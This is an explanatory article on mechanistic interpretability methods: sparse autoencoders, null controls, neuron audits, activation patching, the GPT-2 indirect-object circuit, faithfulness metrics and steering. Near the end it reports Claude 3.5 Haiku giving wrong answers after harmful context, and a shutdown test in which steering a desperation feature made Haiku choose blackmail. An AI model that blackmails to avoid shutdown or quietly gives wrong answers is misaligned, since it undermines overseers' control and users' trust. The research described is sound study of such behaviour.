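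### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

If concepts correspond to directions that involve many neurons, researchers need a way to find those directions. A sparse autoencoder does this with two steps. It first turns a list of activations x into a much longer list of feature strengths f, most of them zero, and then uses f to rebuild the activations as x̂:

f = ReLU(E·x + b)

x̂ = D·f + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. E and D are tables of weights, and b and c are lists of constants. Each column of D is the direction for one feature, so the rebuilt activations are a sum of the directions for the active features, each multiplied by its strength, plus the constant c. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following quantity small:

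loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first part is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the original and rebuilt activations. The second part is the sparsity penalty, which discourages the autoencoder from using many features at once. Researchers also have to control the length of D's columns, because training could otherwise shrink every strength and enlarge the columns to compensate.

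The researchers' choice of λ affects which features they find. For example, one reconstruction of a set of activations might use three features with strengths 2, 1 and 1 and leave an error of 0.5, while another uses one feature with strength 3 and leaves an error of 1.2. With λ = 0.1, the totals (error plus λ times the summed strengths) are 0.9 and 1.5, so training favours three features. With λ = 1, they are 4.5 and 4.2, so it favours one. The loss doesn't measure whether a feature corresponds to a concept or whether the model itself treats it as a unit, but researchers hope that a short list of active features will also be meaningful.

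Anthropic's first large test, in 2023, used a small model with 512 neurons in its MLP. A person rated neurons and features out of 14. The median feature scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form even a rough idea of what it represented. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* that earlier work suggested autoencoder features are cleaner units than neurons, but nobody had quantitatively compared how concepts activate the two.

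### Features from Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

In May 2024, Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, which its customers were using at the time. The team trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the residual stream at one middle layer. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at each token. The blogger Zvi, in *I am the Golden Gate Bridge*, notes that errors fell as the team used more computing power, and that the team confirmed that single neurons were harder to interpret than features. He also reports the team's view that autoencoders have a big advantage over probes because they can reveal concepts that nobody had thought of.

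One feature fired on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it. When the team amplified this feature, Claude brought up the bridge where it wasn't relevant, which is stronger evidence than the firing pattern. According to Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that mapping a model's representations was not enough to explain all its calculations, and did not by itself show that the model was safer.

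The features also gave an incomplete picture of the model. The activations rebuilt from them captured at least 65% of the variance, so up to 35% was missing. In the largest autoencoder, roughly 65% of the features never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million that did. All the features came from a single layer, so they could not show how one layer's features produce the next layer's.

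OpenAI published a similar study of GPT-4 the following month, with an autoencoder of 16 million features. The team replaced the penalty with a rule that keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features at each token. They then ran GPT-4 with the rebuilt activations in place of the real ones. It predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power, which means the autoencoder had left out information that was very important for GPT-4's predictions.

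Other measures can make the same loss seem small. Many studies report the "loss recovered", which compares the effect of using the rebuilt activations with the effect of setting the activations to zero. Suppose a model's prediction error rises from 3.0 to 10.0 with the activations at zero, but only to 3.35 with the rebuilt ones. The autoencoder has then recovered 6.65 of the 7.0 points, or 95%. But setting a layer to zero damages a model so badly that almost any reasonable substitute will score well by comparison, and a rise from 3.0 to 3.35 may undo years of progress in language modelling. In the forum thread *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, one commenter calls these numbers misleadingly big, and another guesses that most autoencoders recover only 1% to 10% of a model's performance on a stricter measure.

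A perfect reconstruction wouldn't settle the matter either. According to the same discussion, a researcher can get one by listing the original neurons, which explains nothing new.

Outsiders can do similar work only on open-weight models. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, lists autoencoders for Qwen3, Qwen 3.5, Gemma 4, Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's gpt-oss models, among others. This lets several teams check claims about the same features.

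Those checks were often disappointing. Astral Codex Ten describes how, by 2024 and 2025, teams mapping the same model had reported different results, and features that seemed precise had turned out to be vague. A feature labelled "God" might fire on any religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no obvious connection to religion. A label based on the strongest activations can easily miss this because it leaves out the many weaker ones.

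### False finds and untrained networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The scanner measured so many spots that some matched the pictures by chance, and the analyses did not correct for this.

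A study that tests many features can also produce false finds by chance. Suppose a researcher tests whether each of 10,000 features is more active on honest answers than on dishonest ones. She counts a feature as a find if its p-value is below 0.001, meaning that a difference at least that large would occur less than once in 1,000 tests if the feature had no connection to honesty. If none of the features has any connection, she should expect 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 finds, and the chance of at least one is over 99.99% if the tests are independent. With 34 million such features, the same threshold would give about 34,000 false finds.

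Ten chance finds are enough to make a convincing figure in a paper, particularly if the researcher gives each a plausible name. One remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk of at least one false find by the number of tests. For a 5% risk, each feature would need a p-value below 0.05 / 10,000 = 0.000005. The less strict Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false finds among all finds. The researcher can also repeat the test on new answers, where each of the ten chance finds would again have a one in 1,000 chance of passing.

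The salmon paper reproduces the problem in BERT. Its team gave BERT random weights, so the network had learned nothing about films or opinions, then fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several patterns in the activations correlated with whether a review was positive or negative at p below 0.05, and a simple probe also predicted this better than chance. The team deliberately did not correct for multiple tests, and does not expect the correlations to survive that correction.

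Such corrections do not remove real effects that come from the input. Positive and negative reviews contain different words, and an untrained network with random weights preserves some of that difference, so a probe may predict sentiment from it however many reviews the researcher uses. That result is statistically sound, but it is not evidence of anything the model learned in training.

The paper recommends a null control, which means running the whole analysis on a network where the mechanism can't exist. If a probe scores 75% on the trained model and 68% on the same architecture with random weights, and guessing scores 50%, the gain from training is 7 points, not 25. The paper's own version of this test eliminated some false discoveries from probing and made the remaining effects much smaller.

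The right comparison depends on the question, and it is not always a model with random weights. To test whether one layer matters, a researcher can randomise only that layer. To test whether a model acquired an ability late in training, they can compare it with an earlier saved version. Rotating the activations at random tests whether individual neurons are special, because it mixes the neurons but keeps the activations' overall geometry.

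Autoencoders did badly on the first of these controls. In 2025, Heap and colleagues trained them on transformers with random weights and scored the features with an automatic method like the one OpenAI had used for neurons, in which a language model writes an explanation and then tests it on other text. The scores were similar to those for trained transformers. This makes sense because even a random network turns the embedding of "the" into similar activations each time. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature for "the", a language model can describe it correctly, and the description will predict new examples very well.

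Heap and colleagues found that some features in the trained models clearly came from learned computation, but average interpretability scores often failed to show whether an autoencoder had found such features. If a study reports only an average score, readers therefore can't tell how much of its result depends on training. More abstract features also deserve more weight than features for single words.

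Another way to judge features is to see whether they help with a practical task. In 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes trained on autoencoder features with probes trained directly on activations, using 113 data sets that each required a yes-or-no classification of text. They also tested four conditions in which features might be expected to help, including very few training examples, incorrect labels, and test data that differed from the training data. The probes trained on features sometimes did better on individual data sets but had no consistent advantage. Google DeepMind also moved effort away from autoencoders after poor results of its own.

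This is a strong result about classification, where the researcher already knows which property to look for and has labelled examples. It is weaker evidence against using autoencoders for their original purpose, finding properties that nobody had labelled. But a feature should at least be good at detecting the concept it supposedly represents, and an ordinary probe was usually just as good at this.

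*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that there is a deeper problem, which statisticians call non-identifiability. Several incompatible explanations may fit the recorded activations equally well, just as two methods of addition can give identical answers. Which explanation a team finds then depends on details such as the data, the random starting point and the sparsity penalty, which would explain why teams get different lists of features from the same model. More data of the same kind won't help. The paper recommends restricting the allowed explanations, for instance by preferring simpler ones, and making more targeted interventions.

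### Cammarata's second look at neurons

On 15 October 2026, Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, published an essay called *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. In it, he argued against a view he had helped to create. In a 2020 paper with Chris Olah, he had presented a neuron in Inception v1, Google's 2014 image model, as an example of one that mixed cats and cars. He now argues that the neuron detects a V shape shared by the face of a cat and the front of a car seen at an angle.

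This reading predicts how the neuron responds to other images, and these predictions are more convincing than the explanation alone. According to Hindustan Times, the neuron also fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds the nose of a bullet train and reports that round shapes inhibit the neuron. It also reports that a revision of 30 October clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V.

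Cammarata thinks that most neurons that seem to mix unrelated patterns arise through what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts by responding to one pattern and comes to respond to related ones during training. One language-model neuron fired on "iy", then on "diy", and eventually on "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Zvi quotes another example, from a frontier language model, in which a neuron fired on "pr", on coded web addresses and on some Bengali text. The addresses, when decoded, contained words with "pr". Cammarata therefore blames much of the supposed disorder on researchers who gave up too early or had poor tools.

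A determined reader can find a theme in almost anything. The newsletter Hyperdimensional describes a hypothetical neuron that fires on red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, and explains that all of them are made in Italy. This explanation could be a real insight into the neuron or a clever story about a random list. To find out, someone would have to check whether the neuron also fires on Italian coffee machines but not on Japanese sports cars.

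The table sets Cammarata's two new audits of language models beside OpenAI's study of 2023:

| | GPT-2 XL, 2023 | GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Qwen3-32B, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the study judged | All 307,200 neurons | A random sample of 500 neurons | Neuron poles, in a preliminary audit |
| Test | Short explanation by GPT-4 captures over half the variance | Neuron has one main meaning | Pole has one main job, often with small related offshoots |
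| Share that passed | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |

Neurons in Qwen3-32B can take large negative values as well as large positive ones, and each end of this range, called a pole, may have its own function. Cammarata estimates that about 7% of the poles have two related functions and that only 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for larger models, including Kimi K3. HeadTopics notes that the figures depend on the thresholds he chose.

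Zvi rightly warns that the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. The figures come from different models, and the first counts neurons while the second counts poles, the two ends of a neuron. If 90% of poles have one main function and the two ends of a neuron are independent, only 81% of neurons would have one main function at each end. Even those neurons could be polysemantic, because the functions at the two ends could be unrelated.

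Comparing the two results for GPT-2 XL avoids these problems, but the tests behind them differ greatly. In 2023, GPT-4 had to write a short explanation that predicted activations token by token. In 2026, Cammarata worked with modern AI tools to judge whether a neuron had one main meaning, and he argues that a neuron with two or three related meanings should count as having "a few grouped meanings". For the "iy" neuron, an explanation such as "words that contain *iy*" would lose points under the 2023 test each time the neuron fired on "do it yourself", but under the 2026 test, this counts as an offshoot.

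If 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons pass, the margin of error for all 307,200 is about 4 percentage points either way. The choice of what counts as one meaning could change the percentage that pass by much more. It would help to have different people judge the same neurons independently, and to apply the same procedure to a version of Qwen3-32B with random weights. Given the results of Heap and colleagues, we can't assume the random version would score close to zero.

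Independent work gives some support to the idea that neurons are useful units. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features, so a similarly small number of them could account for a behaviour. If this holds widely, researchers can skip training an autoencoder, which takes a lot of compute and introduces errors. But a small set of neurons can control a behaviour without each neuron having a clear meaning, so the result supports only part of Cammarata's case.

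IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

He also doubts that labels for neurons would add up to an understanding of the model. Hindustan Times explains his worry that a neuron for pointed objects might do something quite different, even dangerous, when it fires together with one for socks. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, which form about 1.3 trillion pairs and even more larger groups. Cammarata replies, in effect, that understanding builds on itself, because each neuron that researchers understand limits what its neighbours could be doing. That may be true, but to demonstrate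 it Cammarata would have to use the labels to predict behaviour that nobody had yet observed.

Even if every neuron represented only one concept, there could still be superposition elsewhere in the model. Each layer of Qwen3-32B has 25,600 neurons, which all write to a residual stream with 5,120 dimensions. If each neuron writes a different concept in its own direction, the stream has to hold more concepts than it has dimensions. Cammarata's evidence is about whether concepts share neurons, so it does not show that researchers could easily read the stream.

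An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" said the essay might be remembered as a major moment in scientific history. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, since knowing what a neuron mainly does is a small part of knowing how a model produces an answer.

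Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says it is "highly speculative" to hope that his approach might be most of what the field needs. He has promised a technical paper with details of the language-model experiments. IBTimes UK and Exame described it in October as still to come. HeadTopics, writing after the revision of 30 October, doesn't mention the paper and says the research has not been peer reviewed. Until the paper appears, other researchers can test his readings on GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-32B, whose weights are public, but they can't check how he arrived at the 70% and 90% figures.

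## Changing activations to test what causes an answer

A neuron's label describes when the neuron fires, but the model might give the same answer even if the neuron never fired. To find out, researchers change activations during a run and check whether the output changes. They can remove a component's contribution (ablation), copy in its activations from a different run (activation patching), or shift the activations in a chosen direction (steering). The results support claims about interventions, which rank second in strength among the three kinds of claim.

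### Removing a component

Most people would complete the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To test whether a certain attention head helps a model do the same, a researcher runs the prompt once and records the logits. She runs it again, but replaces the head's output with something else and lets the later layers continue from the altered residual stream. If the logit for "Mary" drops, the head was contributing to that answer.

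The simplest replacement for a head's output is zero, but later layers may depend on its usual value. Suppose one of the numbers the head writes is 5.2 when the answer is "Mary" and 4.8 when it is "John". Only the deviation from the average of 5 carries information about the name. Setting the number to zero removes that information, but it also removes the average that later layers may depend on, so the model may fail for an unrelated reason. Mean ablation substitutes the average, which removes only what varies between the prompts. Resample ablation copies the number from another prompt, such as one with different names.

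### Copying activations from another run

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses landmarks to explain activation patching. The researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the activations of one component. She then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", but replaces that component's activations with the saved ones. If the model now outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably matters for recalling where a landmark is.

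Many patches shift the logits without changing the answer, so researchers also measure partial effects. Let the clean prompt be the sentence in which John gives a drink, and the corrupted prompt the same sentence with Mary as the giver, so that "John" becomes the right answer. Suppose the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John" is 3 on the clean run and −1 on the corrupted run. After the researcher copies one head's activations from the clean run into the corrupted one, the difference is 2. The normalised patching score is

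score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.75

A score of 0 means that the patch had no effect, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean result. Scores can also be negative or greater than 1. A second head might also score 0.75, so the score isn't the head's share of the effect. The score also depends on the scale used to measure the result. If we count only the two names, the model gives "Mary" a probability of 95% on the clean run, 27% on the corrupted run and 88% after patching. Applying the same formula to these probabilities gives about 0.9 rather than 0.75.

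### Pushing activations in a direction

In steering, the researcher adds a chosen direction v to the activations h, multiplied by a strength α:

h' = h + αv

She can get v from a difference between average activations, like the cat direction, or from a sparse autoencoder. With an autoencoder, researchers often set the feature's strength to a fixed value. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, do this with the procedure from Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet. They run the activations through the autoencoder and save the reconstruction error. They then change one feature's strength from f to α, rebuild the activations, and add the saved error back. Everything except the edited feature cancels out, which leaves

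h' = h + (α − f)d

where d is the feature's direction. If the feature had a strength of 2 and the researcher sets it to 10, she adds 8 times d. The autoencoder's poor reconstruction therefore does no damage here, although a badly chosen direction or an excessive strength still can.

### A circuit in GPT-2 small

The best-known circuit analysis uses the sentence about Mary and John. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, OpenAI's smallest GPT-2 model, completes such sentences, a task they called indirect object identification. They generated examples from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 examples, the logit for the right name was 3.56 higher on average than the logit for the repeated name, and it was the higher of the two 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports only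 79.7% accuracy for the same model on this task, probably because it also required the right name to have a higher logit than every other word.

One simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. To see whether GPT-2 small does something similar, the team worked backwards from the output. They used path patching, which changes a head's output only along a chosen route, such as directly to the final logits, without changing what the other heads receive. They first found the heads that affect the logits directly, then looked for the heads that affect those heads, and so on.

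They ended up with 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven groups:

| Group | What the heads do in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the next token, "went" |
| Duplicate token heads | Detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before |
| Induction heads | Detect the same repetition by way of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | Reduce the attention that the name movers give to "John" |
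| Name mover heads | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | Lower the logit for "Mary" |
| Backup name mover heads | Copy "Mary" when the name movers are missing |

The team tested each group's supposed role separately. For the three name movers, they calculated what each head would write if it gave all its attention to a single name. That name was among the five most promoted tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The S-inhibition heads passed on two signals, one for the repeated name and one for the position of its first occurrence, and the position mattered more.

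Wang and colleagues then proposed three criteria for judging the whole circuit. One of these, **faithfulness**, requires the circuit to perform about as well as the model. When they mean-ablated everything outside the circuit, the logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, or 87% of the full model's value.

**Completeness** is a stricter test. Let F(M) be the model's average logit difference and F(C) the circuit's. If the circuit contains everything relevant, removing the same set of heads K from both should affect both equally, so |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small for every K. The gap was small when K was a random set of heads or a whole group. But when the team searched for the worst K, they found one with a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit therefore lacks something that the full model can use when those heads are removed.

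**Minimality** requires every head in the circuit to matter in at least one situation. All the heads passed, but some had an effect of only about 1% of the original logit difference.

The faithfulness score alone would have been a poor way to judge a circuit. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads differed from the full model by only 0.1, but the completeness test easily showed that parts were missing.

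The team also used the circuit to predict mistakes. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. When they inserted "Mary had a good day" between the two halves of the example, the logit for the wrong name was higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone didn't cause the increase. This is good evidence that the explanation captures something the model does, although the team admits that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

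### When other components take over

To check that they had found all the name movers, Wang's team ablated the three they knew of at once. They expected this to ruin the model's performance, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because backup heads began to copy the name. The team picked the eight backup heads with the largest effect. Before the ablation, four of them had closely resembled name movers, while others had behaved quite differently.

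The team suspects that dropout caused this. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which encourages the network to develop backup components. Makelov and colleagues cite a 2023 study by McGrath and colleagues that found similar backup behaviour in large language models. An ablation that changes little is therefore weak evidence that a component does nothing in a normal run.

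A component is sufficient for an answer if restoring it alone brings the answer back, and necessary if the answer disappears without it. The two tests can give opposite results, depending on how components combine:

| How two components combine | Patch one of them into a corrupted run | Ablate one of them in a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | Score of 1 | No loss |
| Both have to work | Score of 0 | Complete loss |

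If either of two components is enough to produce an answer, each is sufficient but neither is necessary. A researcher who patches one and gets a perfect score may mistake it for the only mechanism. If both components have to work, patching them one at a time reveals neither. Researchers therefore need to test for both sufficiency and necessity, and to alter components in groups as well as individually. In GPT-2 small, the model still performed well after the ablation of any single MLP after the first, but it could not do the task when all of them were ablated.

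A component can be necessary for a task without being specific to it. Ablating the first MLP harmed the task, but it probably harms many other tasks too, because that layer processes every token before most of the network receives it. Showing that a component serves one task in particular requires testing how ablating it affects unrelated tasks.

### Scores that depend on the ablation

The choice of ablation affects the results more than one might expect. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identify six choices that a researcher has to make:

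- how finely to divide the model into components
- whether to alter a component's whole output or only one of its connections
- what to put in its place
- which tokens to alter
- whether to damage a clean run or repair a corrupted one
- whether to alter the circuit or everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

They then tested Wang's circuit again. Its score of 87% came from mean ablation of whole heads, with the circuit's heads left intact only at specified tokens. Altering connections instead of heads gave substantially higher scores. Resampling and ablating without regard to token position each gave lower scores. Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. The version that best matched Wang's description of the circuit, with specific connections at particular tokens, had a median score well over 100%.

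The score also depended on whether the logit differences were averaged before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. Averaging first gives 2.25 / 2.5 = 90%, whereas averaging the percentages for each prompt gives (75% + 150%) / 2 = 112.5%. Wang's team averaged first. When Miller and colleagues calculated the percentages first, the score was much higher. A few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. The circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

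A score above 100% usually means that the circuit is missing components that counteract the ones it includes. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit for one kind of garden-path sentence, a sentence that leads readers to expect the wrong grammatical structure. The circuit's logit difference was 3.48 times that of the full model, which the paper treats as a sign of missing features.

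Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task, so no single ablation is correct. Mean ablation preserves whatever all the prompts have in common, including the fact that a name should come next, so the resulting circuit explains only which name the model picks. Zero ablation removes this shared information too, so the circuit must include the components that supply it.

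They demonstrate this with tiny transformers that researchers had compiled from written programs, so the right answer was known. In one, a connection carried only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. That connection belongs in the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling. An earlier study had concluded that three automatic circuit-finding methods failed to recover the right circuit. But those methods used or approximated resampling, while the study defined the right circuit by zero ablation. When Miller's team also defined it by resampling and had all the methods test connections, all three recovered it perfectly.

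This is a reasonable defence of circuit analysis, but it means that a faithfulness score, such as a claim that a circuit explains 87% of a behaviour, is nearly meaningless unless researchers state which ablation they used. Orgad and colleagues point to MIB, a 2025 benchmark that lets researchers compare circuit-finding methods on the same tasks.

### Patching through an unused route

Patching a whole head or layer is imprecise because it copies everything the activations carry. To test a single concept, researchers often patch only one direction and leave the rest of the activations unchanged. Makelov and colleagues found that this can produce the expected change in output through a route that the model doesn't normally use.

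They use a very small network to illustrate the problem. It takes a number x, calculates three hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. The output is always x, and it comes entirely from the third value. The first value varies with the input but is multiplied by 0, so it has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output, but it is always 0.

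Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1, which gives hidden values of (1, 0, 1), and patches in activations from a run on 5, which gives (5, 0, 5). The researcher patches only the direction that combines the first two values equally. The two runs differ by 4 in the first value and 0 in the second, so patching along this direction adds 2 to each. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 0×3 + 2×2 + 1×1 = 5, the same as in the run on 5. The patch produces this output even though neither of the first two values carries any information to the output in a normal run.

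The same thing happened in GPT-2 small. The team used an automatic search to find a direction in the eighth layer's MLP that seemed to encode which name came first. Patching it reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names by 46.7%. But patching the entire MLP, which includes that direction, increased the difference by 8%. When the team removed the part of the direction that cannot affect later layers, the reduction shrank to 13.5%.

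A direction in the residual stream passed the same check. Patching it reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, enough to reverse the preference on average, and the reduction was still 127.5% after the team removed the part of the direction with no effect. The direction also lies on the path identified in Wang's circuit. The check takes little extra work, so a study that patches a single direction should include it.

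Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the examples found in practice to how Makelov's team trained and evaluated its directions. The first objection has some force. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that in their small network, the labels "used" and "unused" depend on the axes used to describe the hidden values, and that different axes would make the suspicious direction look like the genuine one. But the choice is less arbitrary in GPT-2 small, because the MLP and the residual stream are separate parts of the model.

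The problem also affects attempts to edit facts. A small change to an MLP's weights can make a model give a new answer about a landmark's location, but Makelov and colleagues show that such an edit can also work by activating a route the model doesn't normally use. The edit may therefore succeed in a layer that never stored the fact.

### Why Claude 3.5 Haiku chose wrong answers

Wang's team studied one kind of sentence in a small model. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) applies the same kind of test to Claude 3.5 Haiku. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) calls Haiku the company's "lightweight production model" and examines it with attribution graphs, which map the features behind a single answer. *Circuits Updates* reports that Haiku answered all 129 questions in a two-choice test correctly. When a statement that the user intended to do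 harm came before the question, it answered only 62 correctly (48.1%).

Claude picked the wrong answer in these cases rather than refusing. But it wasn't consistently misleading the user, because a model that always withheld the right answer would have scored close to 0%, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

The team considered three explanations:

- The harmful context changes which answer the model represents as correct.
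- The model selects the right answer as usual, but a later layer switches it.
- Something prevents the model from selecting the right answer in the first place.

A feature that normally marks correct answers was still more active on the right answer in about 93% of the questions, which is evidence against the first explanation. To test the second, the team looked at the attention heads that normally carry the right answer forward. If the switch came after these heads, they should still have attended mainly to the right answer. They often attended more to the wrong one, so the interference had to come earlier.

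An attention head calculates its shares of attention by comparing a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token. Features can contribute to the query or the key, and a pair of features can raise or lower the resulting attention. The team named one feature in the queries "refuse and redirect" because, in other conversations, it was active when Claude detected harm in a request and offered an alternative. Steering against this feature alone raised accuracy to 93% (120 out of 129). Steering against it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads worked just as well, which is strong evidence that it acts through attention.

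This feature lowered attention to tokens on which "harm detection" features were active. The effect was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. The team found almost no interaction between this feature and the "correct answer" feature.

If this account is right and the heads avoid the right answer because it registers as harmful, lowering harm detection on that answer should fix the problem, but it did not do so consistently. Raising harm detection on the wrong answer worked better and brought accuracy to 81%, though the team had to steer more layers, starting from an earlier one. Anthropic suggests that harm detection may be spread over several features and layers. The autoencoder's reconstruction error also interacted with the refusal feature in ways the team could not yet explain.

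The steering result shows that the refusal feature was necessary for most of the wrong answers on these questions. Researchers could test whether it is also sufficient by raising it on questions without a harmful statement and checking whether Claude gets them wrong. They could also repeat the steering test on new questions, since the team identified the feature and tested it on the same 129. Anthropic presents the work as preliminary and asks readers to treat it like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. The update also reports that the base model, the version before chat training, got every question right even with the harmful statement, so later training may have created the mechanism or extended an existing one.

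### Steering and what a model represents

If steering along a direction makes a model talk about bridges, it is tempting to conclude that the direction is the model's representation of bridges. But a researcher can produce this effect without finding any such representation. Leaving aside a final rescaling step, the logit for a token is w·h, where h is the residual stream after the last layer and w is that token's row in the output table. Adding αw to the stream changes the logit to

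w·(h + αw) = w·h + α‖w‖²

Each of the other logits changes by α times the dot product of w with that token's row. If all these dot products are smaller than ‖w‖², a large enough α makes the chosen token the most likely one. This is almost certainly true in a network with random weights, because random rows with many entries and similar norms are nearly at right angles to each other. The researcher could therefore make such a network output "bridge" even though it has never learned anything about bridges.

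Directions found in a trained model's activations are more informative, but the steering strength still matters. Jørgensen and Hansen tried values of α from 100 to 575 and kept those that produced the best-rated text. A feature may never reach such a value in normal use, in which case the steered run shows how the model responds to an unfamiliar state. Joshi and colleagues cite work by Tan and colleagues in which a probe detected a property accurately, but steering along the same direction didn't reliably change the model's behaviour.

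Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives an example of how a feature's label can mislead. Two features that generally fire on the word "green" were both active on the same token of a question about the colour of grass, and both seemed to promote words related to green. Inhibiting one changed the answer to "Red", but inhibiting the other did not change it. The second feature mattered for the numerical colour codes used in web design. When the team asked for the code for green and inhibited this feature, the model gave the code for blue.

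The team then collected ten groups of similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the features to identify it. The team scored the rankings from 0 (the right feature always came first) to 1 (always last), so random guessing would average 0.5. With only the texts that most strongly activated each feature, Opus scored 0.457, barely better than chance. Adding information about which later features each one affects improved the score to 0.381, and also adding the words that each feature promotes improved it to 0.355. Ten groups is a small sample, but the result suggests that it is hard to tell what a feature does from a description of when it activates.

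The same update describes a test in which a model learns that it faces shutdown and has a chance to blackmail the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognises the test and refuses. Steering it towards one feature related to desperation made it choose blackmail, while steering towards several similar features had no effect. The feature is therefore sensible to monitor, but the experiment can't show that desperation explains Haiku's ordinary decisions, because Haiku usually refuses without steering. To test that, researchers would need to find runs in which the model chose blackmail without steering, then check whether lowering the feature stopped it.

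### Steering compared with a plain request

Someone who wants a model to talk about baseball can also just ask it to. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting on two of Google's Gemma 2 chat models, with 2 billion and 9 billion weights. It used 500 concepts for each task, taken from the labels of existing autoencoder features, and tested two layers in each model. For every method, the model had to respond to ordinary instructions while working the concept into its answer.

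A separate language model gave each response 0, 1 or 2 points for how well it included the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent text. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. If any rating is zero, the score is zero, as happens when steering is so strong that the model only repeats "baseball".

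Prompting scored highest, followed by fine-tuning, and autoencoders were not competitive. Simple differences between average activations beat autoencoders at both steering and detecting concepts. Among the other steering methods, only a new one from Wu and colleagues, which learns a single direction from labelled examples, came close to prompting and fine-tuning.

This result matters a lot for anyone who hopes to control models with autoencoders, but less for using autoencoders in experiments. A prompt changes activations throughout the model, so a prompt that works can't show which of them caused the answer. Steering one feature can at least test a specific hypothesis about the cause, as it did for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

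Jørgensen and Hansen argue that AxBench understated autoencoders' performance. They suspected that the features' labels, written by language models, were part of the problem. They relabelled features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts. A feature that fired on posts tagged "baseball" and rarely on others got that label. They then removed features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, kept the 50 best matches, and chose a steering strength for each. On the 9-billion-weight Gemma 2 model, these features performed almost as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few weights, but not as well as prompting.

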